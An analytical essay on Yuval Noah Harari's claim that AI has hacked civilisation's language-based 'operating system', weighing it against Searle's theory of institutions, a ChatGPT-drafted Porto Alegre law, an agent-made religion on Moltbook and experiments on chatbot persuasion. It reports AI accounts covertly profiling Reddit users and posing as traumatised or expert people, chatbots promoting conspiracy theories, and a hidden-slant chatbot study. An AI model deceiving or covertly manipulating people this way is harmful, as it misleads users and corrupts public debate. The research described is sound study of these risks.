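# Harari's argument that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation

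## What does the essay argue, and where did the argument come from?

On 28 April 2023 The Economist published an essay by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari under the headline *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*. Harari argues that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers civilisation through its command of language, even without killer robots or conscious machines. In his account, laws, money, religions and nations all run on language, much as programs run on a computer's operating system, the base software they depend on, so whoever masters language can change all of them. He had in mind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn to read, write and converse from vast amounts of text. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, an early response, called the argument more sophisticated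 than the usual Luddite scare.

### Shared fictions and hackable humans

Harari received his doctorate from Oxford in 2002, has lectured in history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and holds a research fellowship at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His books have sold over 50 million copies, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Yuval Noah Harari*. The best known, *Sapiens* (2011 in Hebrew, 2014 in English), already contains the first half of the 2023 argument. In *The Sapiens Secret of Success*, a short summary of his thesis, Harari writes that at least six human species lived on earth about 70,000 years ago, and none of them had much effect on it. One survived and took over. He attributes its success to an ability no other animal has, which is to talk about things that exist only in the imagination, such as gods, nations, money and human rights.

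These inventions matter because they let strangers work together. A few dozen people can cooperate because they know one another, but millions can do so only if they believe the same story. LitCharts' *Fiction, Cooperation, and Culture*, a study guide to Sapiens, includes Harari's example of the carmaker Peugeot. The company owns factories and sells cars, but it is distinct from both, and it exists because people and courts act as if it did. In the Smithsonian Magazine interview *What Makes Humans Different*, Harari said money is the one fiction that every society now accepts. He said a dollar bill has no value outside the collective imagination, yet everybody believes in it. A shared fiction in this sense exists because many people accept the same story or rule, and the term does not imply fraud. Harari calls such things cultural artefacts in the Economist essay.

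The word "hack" came into Harari's work separately. His January 2020 Davos speech, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020), gave the equation B × C × D = AHH!: biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to hack humans. Hacking people meant understanding them better than they understand themselves, and so being able to predict and steer their decisions. He illustrated the danger with a North Korean whose bracelet reports blood pressure and brain activity to the state while the leader speaks on the radio. By 2023 he had dropped the biology. In the later argument, a chatbot needs only a conversation, and the target is the language people share instead of each person's body. He still held that AI need not be very advanced to be disruptive. In 2020 he had already set aside rebellious robots and said that "far more primitive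 AI" could upset the global balance.

### From ChatGPT to The Economist

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers.

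Harari's argument took shape the following spring, alongside Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, who were known for criticising social media. On 9 March 2023 they gave a talk, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin 2023), to a private gathering of technologists in San Francisco. The talk already contained much of what Harari would publish in The Economist seven weeks later: the race between companies to win an intimate place in people's lives, the comparison with drug testing, and the reply that reckless release, not caution, would make the West lose to China. Harris and Raskin also credited their "friend Yuval Harari" with the remark that AI is to the symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Raskin explained that non-humans able to create persuasive narratives would amount to a "zero-day vulnerability for the operating system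 of humanity", meaning a flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has a repair for it. It is therefore unclear which of the three men coined the operating-system metaphor.

They used it together on 24 March, when The New York Times printed *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023). The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a podcast of the San Francisco talk, came out the same day. Fortune (2023) covered the article alongside a blog post in which Bill Gates ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. Harari also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

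In the newspaper article, Harari and colleagues call language the operating system of human culture and write that AI, by mastering it, "is seizing the master key to civilization". The article opens with a survey of AI researchers in which, they report, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 10% or more. Harari's Economist essay is more concrete than the article, and its largest claim is more extreme. He left out the survey, the master key metaphor and a long passage on social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, which humanity lost. He added the QAnon cult, a Google engineer's attachment to a chatbot, the all-knowing AI adviser, a rule that AI must disclose that it is an AI, and the claim that human history may be about to end.

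The day after the essay appeared, Harari gave a longer spoken version, *AI and the future of humanity* (2023), at the Frontiers Forum, a science conference in Montreux. Whole paragraphs match the essay, and he repeats the master key and the social media passage. He also states several assumptions that the essay left implicit, and he narrows his demand. The open letter had called for a pause in giant AI experiments, but in Montreux he said research could continue as long as governments stopped the release of new tools to the public.

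### The argument step by step

Harari does not number the steps of his argument, and he moves between statements, examples and questions without marking the change. The steps are as follows, in order.

1. Human culture consists almost entirely of language. Harari asserts this and illustrates it with human rights, which nobody has found in DNA, with gods, and with money, more than 90% of which is digital information and not even banknotes.

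2. AI can now manipulate and generate language, whether as words, sounds or images. He asserts this as well, in a single sentence, and cites no test or measurement.

3. AI may soon do so better than the average human. This he only poses as a question: what would happen "once" a non-human intelligence surpasses the average person at telling stories, composing melodies, drawing images and writing laws and scriptures? With "once" in place of "if", the question takes the event for granted.

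4. AI can therefore produce the stories, laws and scriptures of a culture, and form relationships with its members. He supports this mainly with illustrations, among them mass-produced political content in the 2024 American election and a future cult whose sacred texts come from a machine. Most of these are about what might happen. He makes one flat assertion about the present, that AI "has just gained the ability to mass-produce intimate relationships with millions of people".

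5. AI can thereby reshape beliefs and institutions. On beliefs he is fairly definite: he asserts that the new tools would have an immense influence on opinions, even without any emotional attachment, if people came to rely on a single adviser. On institutions he only asks how history will run once AI has taken charge of culture and turns out laws and religions of its own.

6. Democracy is a conversation, and conversation relies on language, so democracy is exposed. He asserts both premises and hedges the conclusion, writing that AI "could" destroy meaningful conversation and democracy with it. The hedge disappears in his closing lines, where a person's inability to tell a human from an AI simply is the end of democracy.

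7. Governments should therefore regulate AI tools before companies release them. This is a recommendation, which he defends by analogy with the approval of medicines.

Harari's argument is weakest when it moves from AI producing language to AI controlling institutions. An AI that commands language can draft a statute or a scripture, but that doesn't mean a parliament will pass the statute or a congregation will revere the scripture. At this point Harari mostly asks questions instead of making claims. It is fair for a historian to raise these questions, but they don't establish that AI will run human institutions.

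### "Has hacked" and "could"

Harari ends his first paragraph by claiming that AI "has thereby hacked the operating system of our civilisation". The same claim is in the headline, which an editor may have written. Five weeks earlier, Harari and colleagues had written only that AI "can now hack and manipulate" that operating system. After the opening, most of the essay is about what could happen. Harari writes that AI could hone its messages, people may come to use one adviser, we might find ourselves arguing with bots, and AI might destroy our civilisation.

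A charitable reading reconciles the two by taking Harari to mean that AI has already gained entry to language and that the damage is still to come. In computing, an intruder has hacked a system as soon as they get in. But his passage on democracy describes what could follow "when AI hacks language", as if this had not yet happened. The headline is best read as a vivid way of saying that AI now generates language, the second step above. The essay gives no evidence that AI had already taken control of an institution by April 2023.

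Harari has since made the claim more firmly, replacing the "could" of 2023 with "will". At Davos in 2026, Harari (2026), in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, said that AI will take over anything made of words, and applied this in turn to the legal system, books and religion. Each prediction is still conditional. For example, he said AI will take over law if laws are made of words. He also allowed that feelings, and wisdom that words cannot express, might remain with humans.

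### Two claims of different size

The essay argues that, in the near term, AI that writes and converses well can manipulate people and damage public debate. It also argues that AI will eventually take over the making of culture and end the human-dominated part of history. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other.

Early in the essay, Harari writes that worrying about school essays "misses the big picture", and turns to elections and cults. Several paragraphs later, after describing an AI adviser that would put newspapers and advertisers out of business, he writes that even these scenarios fail to capture the big picture, and that the subject is "potentially the end of human history". He defines history as the interaction between biological needs, such as food and sex, and cultural creations, such as religions and laws. If something other than humans makes the culture, he argues,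 history continues but humans no longer dominate it.

This second stage, unlike the first, requires AI to be original. A competent imitation of a human pamphlet is enough for propaganda, but AI must produce a culture of its own to end human-dominated history. Harari accordingly asserts that AI, unlike the printing press or radio, can create "completely new ideas". He concedes that it will probably begin by imitating the human examples in its training. Only later would it move beyond them, so that "in the coming decades" people might live inside the dreams of an alien intelligence, his term for a non-human mind with ideas of its own. Speaking in Montreux, he gave a shorter timetable, saying that AI could "eat the whole of human culture" within a few years.

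Harari then warns that AI could trap humanity behind a curtain of illusions that people could not tear away or even notice. He compares this danger to three older ideas about illusion. The seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes imagined a malicious demon that fabricated everything he saw and heard. Plato described prisoners chained in a cave who take the shadows on its wall for reality. Hindu and Buddhist sages taught that humans live within Maya, a world of illusions.

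The images provide no evidence, and they fit awkwardly with Sapiens. If money and nations are shared fictions, as the book argues, people have always lived among fictions and owe their large-scale cooperation to them. Harari himself writes that humans have lived for millennia inside the dreams of other humans. The harm must then come either from AI replacing humans as the author of these fictions or from people losing the ability to notice and revise them. He does not say which, though only the second would make the new condition a prison. An illusion that nobody can detect is also hard to test for. In the talk, he tries to address this difficulty by pointing to social media. He says primitive algorithms that only selected human posts had already left Americans unable to agree on who won an election.

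### What the argument requires

Harari argues that AI could threaten humanity without being conscious. In the essay he writes that there is no indication that AI has any consciousness or feelings, but that people can still become attached to it, which he calls "fake intimacy". In the talk he adds that AI doesn't need to be able to move around the physical world either, and that science fiction wrongly treats both abilities as milestones AI must pass before it becomes a threat. If violence ever served its purposes, he says, AI could persuade humans to pull the trigger.

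The near-term claim also does not require superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Harari does not put it in those words in either text, but it is a fair inference from the essay, where he sets the threshold at the ability of the average human. He came close to saying it in Montreux, when a member of the online audience asked whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across all intellectual tasks, might already exist. He thought it very unlikely, and added that it was not needed "to threaten the foundations of civilization".

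In his answer, he also said that artificial general intelligence "is really the end of human history", the same phrase the essay uses for AI's takeover of culture. This suggests that his long-term claim may depend on much more capable systems than his near-term one. In both the newspaper article and the talk, he also imagines an AI that exploits human weaknesses with "superhuman efficiency", and he compares its future in art, politics and religion with chess, where no human can hope to win. The essay includes neither point, so its argument requires less capable AI than the other two versions do.

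Harari's call for haste depends on an even stronger premise. He writes that nuclear weapons cannot invent better nuclear weapons, whereas AI "can make exponentially more powerful AI", so the world needs a regulator "yesterday". He offers no support for this in the essay. Harris and Raskin had given some in March. One group of researchers, they said, had got a language model to generate and select its own training data, and another had trained a model that made a quarter of the code it worked on two and a half times faster. Raskin acknowledged that nobody had yet fully applied the coding method to the model itself. These were early signs that AI could help to improve AI, but they didn't prove that the improvement would be exponential. Without that premise, the case for acting before anyone has measured the harm would be weaker, but there would still be reason to favour safety checks, because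 a chatbot that manipulates voters does harm whether or not it can build its successor.

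## Does writing a culture's words mean controlling the culture?

### How words make institutions

Harari's premise that institutions run on language has a serious philosophical defence in the work of John Searle, which Harari's essay does not mention. Searle spent decades asking how money, governments and marriages can exist in a world of physical particles. Most utterances either describe the world or try to get somebody to change it. A smaller class, which he calls declarations, makes something true by representing it as true. For example, a chairman ends a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* argues that declarations create and maintain all human institutions.

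They do this by assigning a status function, Searle's term for a role that a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A pocket knife cuts because of its shape, but a twenty-euro note buys lunch because people accept it as money. The general form is "X counts as Y in context C", and the Y at one level can serve as the X at the next. Certain noises count as an English sentence, certain sentences count as a promise, some promises count as a contract, and entering one kind of contract counts as getting married. Sometimes there is no physical X, as with a corporation or the money in a bank account.

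Searle also treats language as the institution that all the others depend on. A tribe might have a language without money, property or government, he writes, but it could hardly have those without a language. This is about as good a case as anyone has made for Harari's operating-system metaphor. Some philosophers think Searle goes too far. Colin McGinn, whom Tieffenbach quotes, asks why it isn't enough for people to regard certain things as money and use them that way, without anyone saying so. *Restructuring Searle’s Making the Social World* likewise argues that Searle overestimates the role of language. If these critics are right, every institution depends partly on habit and use, which a machine that only writes cannot reach.

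Even on Searle's own account, though, words alone are not enough. A passer-by cannot adjourn a meeting by announcing that it is adjourned, because the speaker needs standing and the others have to go along with him. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) applies this to language models, arguing that they can reproduce the register of a judge or a legislature but do not speak from an office, under an obligation, or with any accountability to a public. Harari should accept this point, because in *Sapiens* he makes a shared fiction depend on the people who share it.

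Searle, without having AI in mind, describes one way around the gap between writing a culture's words and controlling the culture. People can give someone a status without any rule or ceremony. If a group gets used to saying that it had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, Sally has become the boss. An AI system that officials always consulted before deciding could acquire authority in the same way, without any parliament voting on it. This is a better argument for Harari's conclusion than the one he gives, because it relies on what people come to do with AI and not on how well AI writes.

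### From a chatbot's draft to a binding law

A law about water meters shows how much of this can happen in practice. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people, gave ChatGPT a 49-word instruction to write a municipal bill that would stop the water department charging property owners to replace stolen meters. ChatGPT returned eight articles and a justification cut short by a length limit. Rosário's office filed the text unchanged on 7 June.

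The council's drafting section noticed the missing ending, and Rosário's office went back to ChatGPT for a shorter justification. A document from the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, the city council, shows the chatbot's articles beside the drafting section's revision. The staff combined the chatbot's articles into one new article of an existing 1987 law, replaced the property owner with the user of the service, and deleted a clause that would have let the water department add its own rules. Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, reported that Rosário put the proposal to his colleagues without making any changes. Rosário himself made none, but the council's staff had revised the articles before the vote.

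The committee on constitution and justice could have objected next, but it cleared the bill in August by seven votes to none, with Rosário among the seven. Its opinion, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023), relies on the rule that any councillor may propose a law unless the subject is reserved for the executive. ChatGPT had no such right, so the bill needed Rosário to propose it. The 36-member council approved it unanimously in October, and five councillors signed the final wording, the *Redação Final* (2023). The bill became binding only when Mayor Sebastião Melo signed it on 23 November. Six days later, Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

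People therefore held every formal power along the way, but ChatGPT, unlike a printing press, contributed some of the bill's content. Rosário had asked only for a ban on the charge. ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline for replacing the meter, an exemption from water charges if the department missed the deadline, and an exception for negligent customers. All three are in the *Lei Complementar Nº 993, de 23 de novembro de 2023* (2023), the law that the mayor signed. Rosário was pleased with the exemption and kept it, "even though it wasn't mine", according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024).

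The case is an easy test of what a council will accept. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reported that Rosário deliberately chose a boring law that he expected to pass easily. He also kept its origin secret, and told Jeantet and Savarese that the proposal would never have reached a vote otherwise. The councillors accepted it as a colleague's bill, so they had no chance to decide whether they would accept one written by a machine. The council president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called it a dangerous precedent, but then changed his mind and said the practice was going to be a trend. In Massachusetts, Senator Barry Finegold had openly used ChatGPT to help write a bill on AI, but nobody had voted on it by the end of November 2023.

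Harari's worry becomes more plausible as such bills become common. If busy legislators stop reading what they pass, whoever or whatever writes the drafts will decide much of the law's content, even though humans still sign every bill. That would be a real transfer of influence, though a legislature could reverse it by reading its bills.

### Sacred texts and believers

Religion looks like an easier target than law, because a prophet can gain followers without holding office. Harari's example is QAnon, an American conspiracy movement that formed around anonymous online messages known as Q drops. Followers collected these messages and revered and interpreted them as a sacred text. Harari writes that, as far as anyone knows, humans wrote all of them and bots only helped spread them. He thinks AI may soon write a cult's revered texts for the first time, giving them the non-human source that religions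 have always claimed for their holy books.

The comparison with QAnon works up to a point. Nobody needed to know who Q was, so a machine could have written the messages and the followers might never have noticed. But the movement depended mostly on its followers, who chose these posts for study out of all the anonymous posts on the internet and built the doctrine by interpreting them. AI makes such posts easier to produce, but they were already plentiful.

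Something close to Harari's prediction seemed to come true in early 2026, when Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and people mostly watch, acquired a religion called Crustafarianism within days of opening. Fortune (2026) reported that it had five tenets and a scripture, "The Book of Molt". Its theology treated consciousness as a kind of molting and promised survival through backups of SOUL.md, a file that holds an agent's personality. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of 27,269 agents on the site, describes the religion as emerging organically, but counts 153 posts in its forum and 51 subscribers, fewer than one for every 500 agents.

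Other researchers doubted that the agents had founded anything. People set up the agents and can give them personalities, as Michigan Public (2026) explained, so a sermon on Moltbook may simply be what an owner asked for. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes, but left open whether they came from prompts, coordination among agents, or both. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined when agents posted and traced Crustafarianism to agents with irregular timing, which it treats as a sign of human control. When operators later had to reconfigure their agents' access by hand, the themes that the study attributed to humans became between 2.5 and 7.2 times less common, which suggests that people had been sustaining them. Timing is indirect evidence, but unlike a count of posts, it bears on where the religion came from.

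An agent converted by running the religion's installation command, which overwrote its SOUL.md file and memory with a version containing the new gospel. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studied self-spreading ideas among AI agents, found that one agent accounted for most of the Crustafarian posts. A little activity continued after that agent slowed down, and human operators who took an interest in the website may have contributed to the spread. The study concluded that probably no idea of this kind had spread successfully on Moltbook, despite several attempts.

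None of this amounts to a cult in Harari's sense, which requires people who revere what a machine wrote. Subscribing agents have not changed how they act because of a doctrine, and curious operators have not converted. Harari still treated the believers as hypothetical in January 2026, when he asked an audience at Davos to suppose that AIs had created a religion and won the faith of millions. AI can now write a scripture, a theology and a liturgy in an afternoon, but whether it can win a congregation depends on persuasion and attachment.

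### Can AI have new ideas?

Harari's long-term claim depends on AI having ideas of its own, which no printing press had. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a later essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he illustrates the contrast with Gutenberg's press, which could copy the Bible but could not write new commentary on it.

The most developed alternative appeared in The Economist less than eight weeks after Harari's essay. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) start from an internet meme that draws the language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, hiding behind a friendly mask. They were answering people in Silicon Valley who fear that a superhuman AI will displace humanity, but their reply also applies to Harari's alien intelligence. They argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older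 cousins of language models.

Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the argument, explains what language models have in common with markets and bureaucracies. No one person can know everything needed to run a modern economy. A maker of car batteries doesn't need to understand lithium mining, because the price of lithium condenses what matters. A bureaucracy similarly reduces millions of lives to categories that officials can handle. Both systems are indispensable, and both can crush people without anyone intending it. A language model also condenses what humans have written and returns it in a strange new form. On this view, the alien that Harari thinks we have just met is made of our own words, and people have lived among inhuman systems for two centuries.

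Two years later Farrell and Shalizi set out the position in the journal Science with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe large models as a cultural technology that, like print or libraries, passes on and reorganises what humans have produced, and also as a social technology, like markets. They call it a mistake to regard the models primarily as intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants. Rosário described his bill in much the same way, saying that councillors often copy a similar law from another city and that ChatGPT does this in its own fashion.

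Farrell and colleagues are more careful about new ideas than the title of their Science article suggests. They argue that people can form new beliefs and values, that today's models are very far from being able to do so, and that making the models bigger won't give them this ability. Because the models learn what is typical, they are least reliable in rare or entirely new situations, and they may make culture more uniform. But Farrell and colleagues also think the models could reveal connections across human knowledge that no individual has seen, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day match the human abilities.

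That day has since come closer. In 2026 AI systems solved famous problems that had defeated generations of mathematicians, and the solutions could not have been in the training data. A defender of the cultural-technology view can still call them recombinations of existing mathematics, but so is most human mathematics. If every new idea counts as recombination, the term no longer distinguishes people from machines. Harari was right that AI, unlike a printing press, can produce new ideas.

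Mathematics is nonetheless an unusual part of culture. A proof is valid if each step follows from the one before, which a computer can check, and it stays valid even if nobody likes it. No comparable check exists for a currency, a marriage custom or a creed. These are status functions in Searle's sense, and they fail if people don't accept them. The mathematical successes also answered questions that humans had posed and cared about. They are strong evidence that AI can find new truths, but much weaker evidence that it can invent values and get a society to live by them.

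The older comparison with markets and bureaucracies doesn't offer much comfort either, since both reorganised the world without having ideas of their own. Farrell and colleagues say that treating AI as a cultural technology makes its potential impact larger. Farrell points to a danger inside institutions. A citizen can in principle follow the paper trail of an official decision and make a reasonable guess at why it went against him, but a language model's workings are much harder to trace. A government that relied on such models could become less accountable even if they never produced an original thought. The history of markets and bureaucracies suggests that AI could have power over culture without the originality that Harari's long-term claim treats as essential.

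### Everything made of words

Harari made the argument again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when he predicted that AI would take over everything made of words. One of his examples was Judaism, which he said gives ultimate authority to words in books and gives humans authority only for learning them. An AI could easily remember every Jewish book, which no person can do. Harari asked what happens to a religion of the book when the greatest expert on the book is an AI.

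This is a better question than the one about new cults, because the congregation already exists. Knowing the texts does not by itself make anyone a rabbi, and a community could keep reserving the title for people. But if its members habitually took their questions to the machine first, authority might gradually pass to it, as it did to Sally.

Harari made an exception for feelings and for wisdom beyond words. An AI can describe love better than any poet, he said, "but these are just words". This is an odd place to draw the boundary, because laws also depend on something that is neither words nor feelings, an arrangement among people about whose words count. To become law in Porto Alegre, ChatGPT's draft needed someone with the right to propose it, a vote and a signature.

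Harari comes close to conceding this at the end of the talk. He asked the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to act in financial markets, courts and churches, and warned that in ten years somebody else would have decided for them. Legal personhood is a clear case of a status function. Governments created it for corporations by declaration, and they could do the same for AI or refuse. If AI comes to hold institutional power openly, a human decision like this is a more likely cause than its skill with language.

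Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that talk like Harari's hides the companies responsible. Her objection fits the sentence "AI will take over the legal system", which leaves out who builds the AI, sells it to a court or signs the contract. Harari had already argued in the talk that AI is an agent and not a tool, comparing it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He also told the story of the British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies. The mercenaries noticed how weak he was and took the country.

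By 2026 the word "agent" fitted many AI systems better than it had fitted the chatbots of 2023, and it is fair to warn that a system acting on its own may do things its owner never chose. That alone does not free the owner of responsibility. In Harari's story, the king did the hiring. Harari also predicted that AI "immigrants" would be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States, so his own account still gives companies a role. An employer can be held responsible for what an employee does at work, even though the employee has a mind of his own, and a legislature could apply a similar rule to AI companies without first settling whether their products can think.

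## Can AI change minds and win attachment without consciousness or superintelligence?

Harari's essay names three ways AI could influence people. It could refine its messages until they work, form intimate relationships with people and exploit those relationships, or become an all-knowing adviser that people consult about everything, which he calls an oracle. He had little evidence for any of these in April 2023. Researchers have since tested chatbots on tens of thousands of people and measured the effects, mostly on their political opinions.

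### Honed messages

In a passage that Econlib quoted, Harari wrote that it is pointless to try to change a bot's declared opinions, while the bot "could hone its messages so precisely" that it may well change ours. He assumes that chatbots can change minds in conversation, and that they do it by tailoring the message to the person.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested both assumptions on 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Compared with people who had no conversation, they moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side on average across conditions. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message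 by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial change.

The first assumption therefore holds, at least for people paid to take part in a study. The second has much weaker support. Some of the models received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and others were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped far more. The effect was 10.6 points with that instruction, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Argyle et al. (2025) also found that tailored messages did little better than a single generic one. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found little benefit from conversation either.

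A chatbot does adapt to what the other person says in conversation, so Harari's claim about honing may still be partly right. A file on the person added little. Researchers had already shown that bots could compile such files covertly. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on Reddit over four months. The bots inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts, and some claimed professional authority or a personal trauma. The analysis describes these tactics but does not measure whether they changed anyone's mind.

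If AI persuades mostly through facts, it matters whether they are true. An automated check rated 81% of the claims in the British conversations accurate, but accuracy was lower under the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors probably came from making so many claims, because telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

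Chatbots can also change people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them much less able to promote the theory, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that had to argue without evidence was far less persuasive than every other version. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

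Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. By that standard, much of what these experiments measured is persuasion, whereas Harari mostly fears manipulation. The distinction is less reassuring if people often can't tell good reasons from bad ones, as the next round of experiments suggests.

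### Against the best human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with a chatbot or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. They had time to prepare and could win £1,000 bonuses.

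The AI beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Coaching with a tool that let the debaters practise against the same AI narrowed their deficit only to 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage came from its speed and the length of its replies. It replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI to a debater's pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and the coached debaters were as persuasive as it was. Participants trusted a persuader who made many false claims nearly as much as one who made few.

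In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p. Donating is real behaviour, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from changing a vote.

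The effects also faded. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still affected donations after four and a half months. All the participants were paid volunteers talking by text to a stranger, so the results may not apply to messages from a doctor or a friend, which can be unusually effective because people know the sender.

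In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute conversation with AI moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. Opinions on policy questions shifted more, presumably because people hold firmer views about candidates.

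Harari warned people not to waste time arguing with bots, but arguing back seems to offer some protection against their influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI couldn't hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so they saw little reason to defend their own.

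### Slow and hidden influence

Harari's curtain of illusions, in which a trusted adviser gradually shapes people's view of the world, is a darker prospect than a nine-minute debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closest to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

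Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The contrast counts against the gradual, hidden version of Harari's near-term claim. It also fits the other experiments' finding that a chatbot persuades by delivering many relevant factual claims, which it can hardly do without the user noticing that it is making a case. It must also wait for the user to raise the subject, and users may not often bring up most economic policies. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

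However, the study covers only one policy over eight weeks, while Harari was thinking of changes to a whole worldview over years. A hidden slant might work better on subjects where people have no opinion to defend. The 21-point change also may not last, given how much the effects faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but would not transform campaigning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments. Successful covert influence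 would be difficult to detect, so this lack of evidence supports his view less strongly than the eight-week trial, which tested for an effect directly and found very little.

### Fake intimacy

Harari thought that intimacy would persuade people where argument alone might not. His example was Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer at Google who worked on a chatbot called LaMDA. In June 2022 Lemoine said publicly that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Malik's column *Fantasy fears and real issues* (2022) quotes the chatbot as saying, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Google dismissed Lemoine's claims and fired him in July.

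Harari thought the claim was probably false and found Lemoine's behaviour more interesting. He asked what else a chatbot could induce people to do if it could lead a man to risk his job for it. In a 2024 New York Times essay, which ISPR reposted as *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024), he added that Lemoine was a devout Christian who felt a moral duty to protect LaMDA from digital death.

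The Lemoine episode shows that technical knowledge does not make someone immune to persuasion by a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about intimacy, because Lemoine acted on a conviction about LaMDA's moral status, which a person might hold without feeling any affection for LaMDA. He was also only one of many people at Google.

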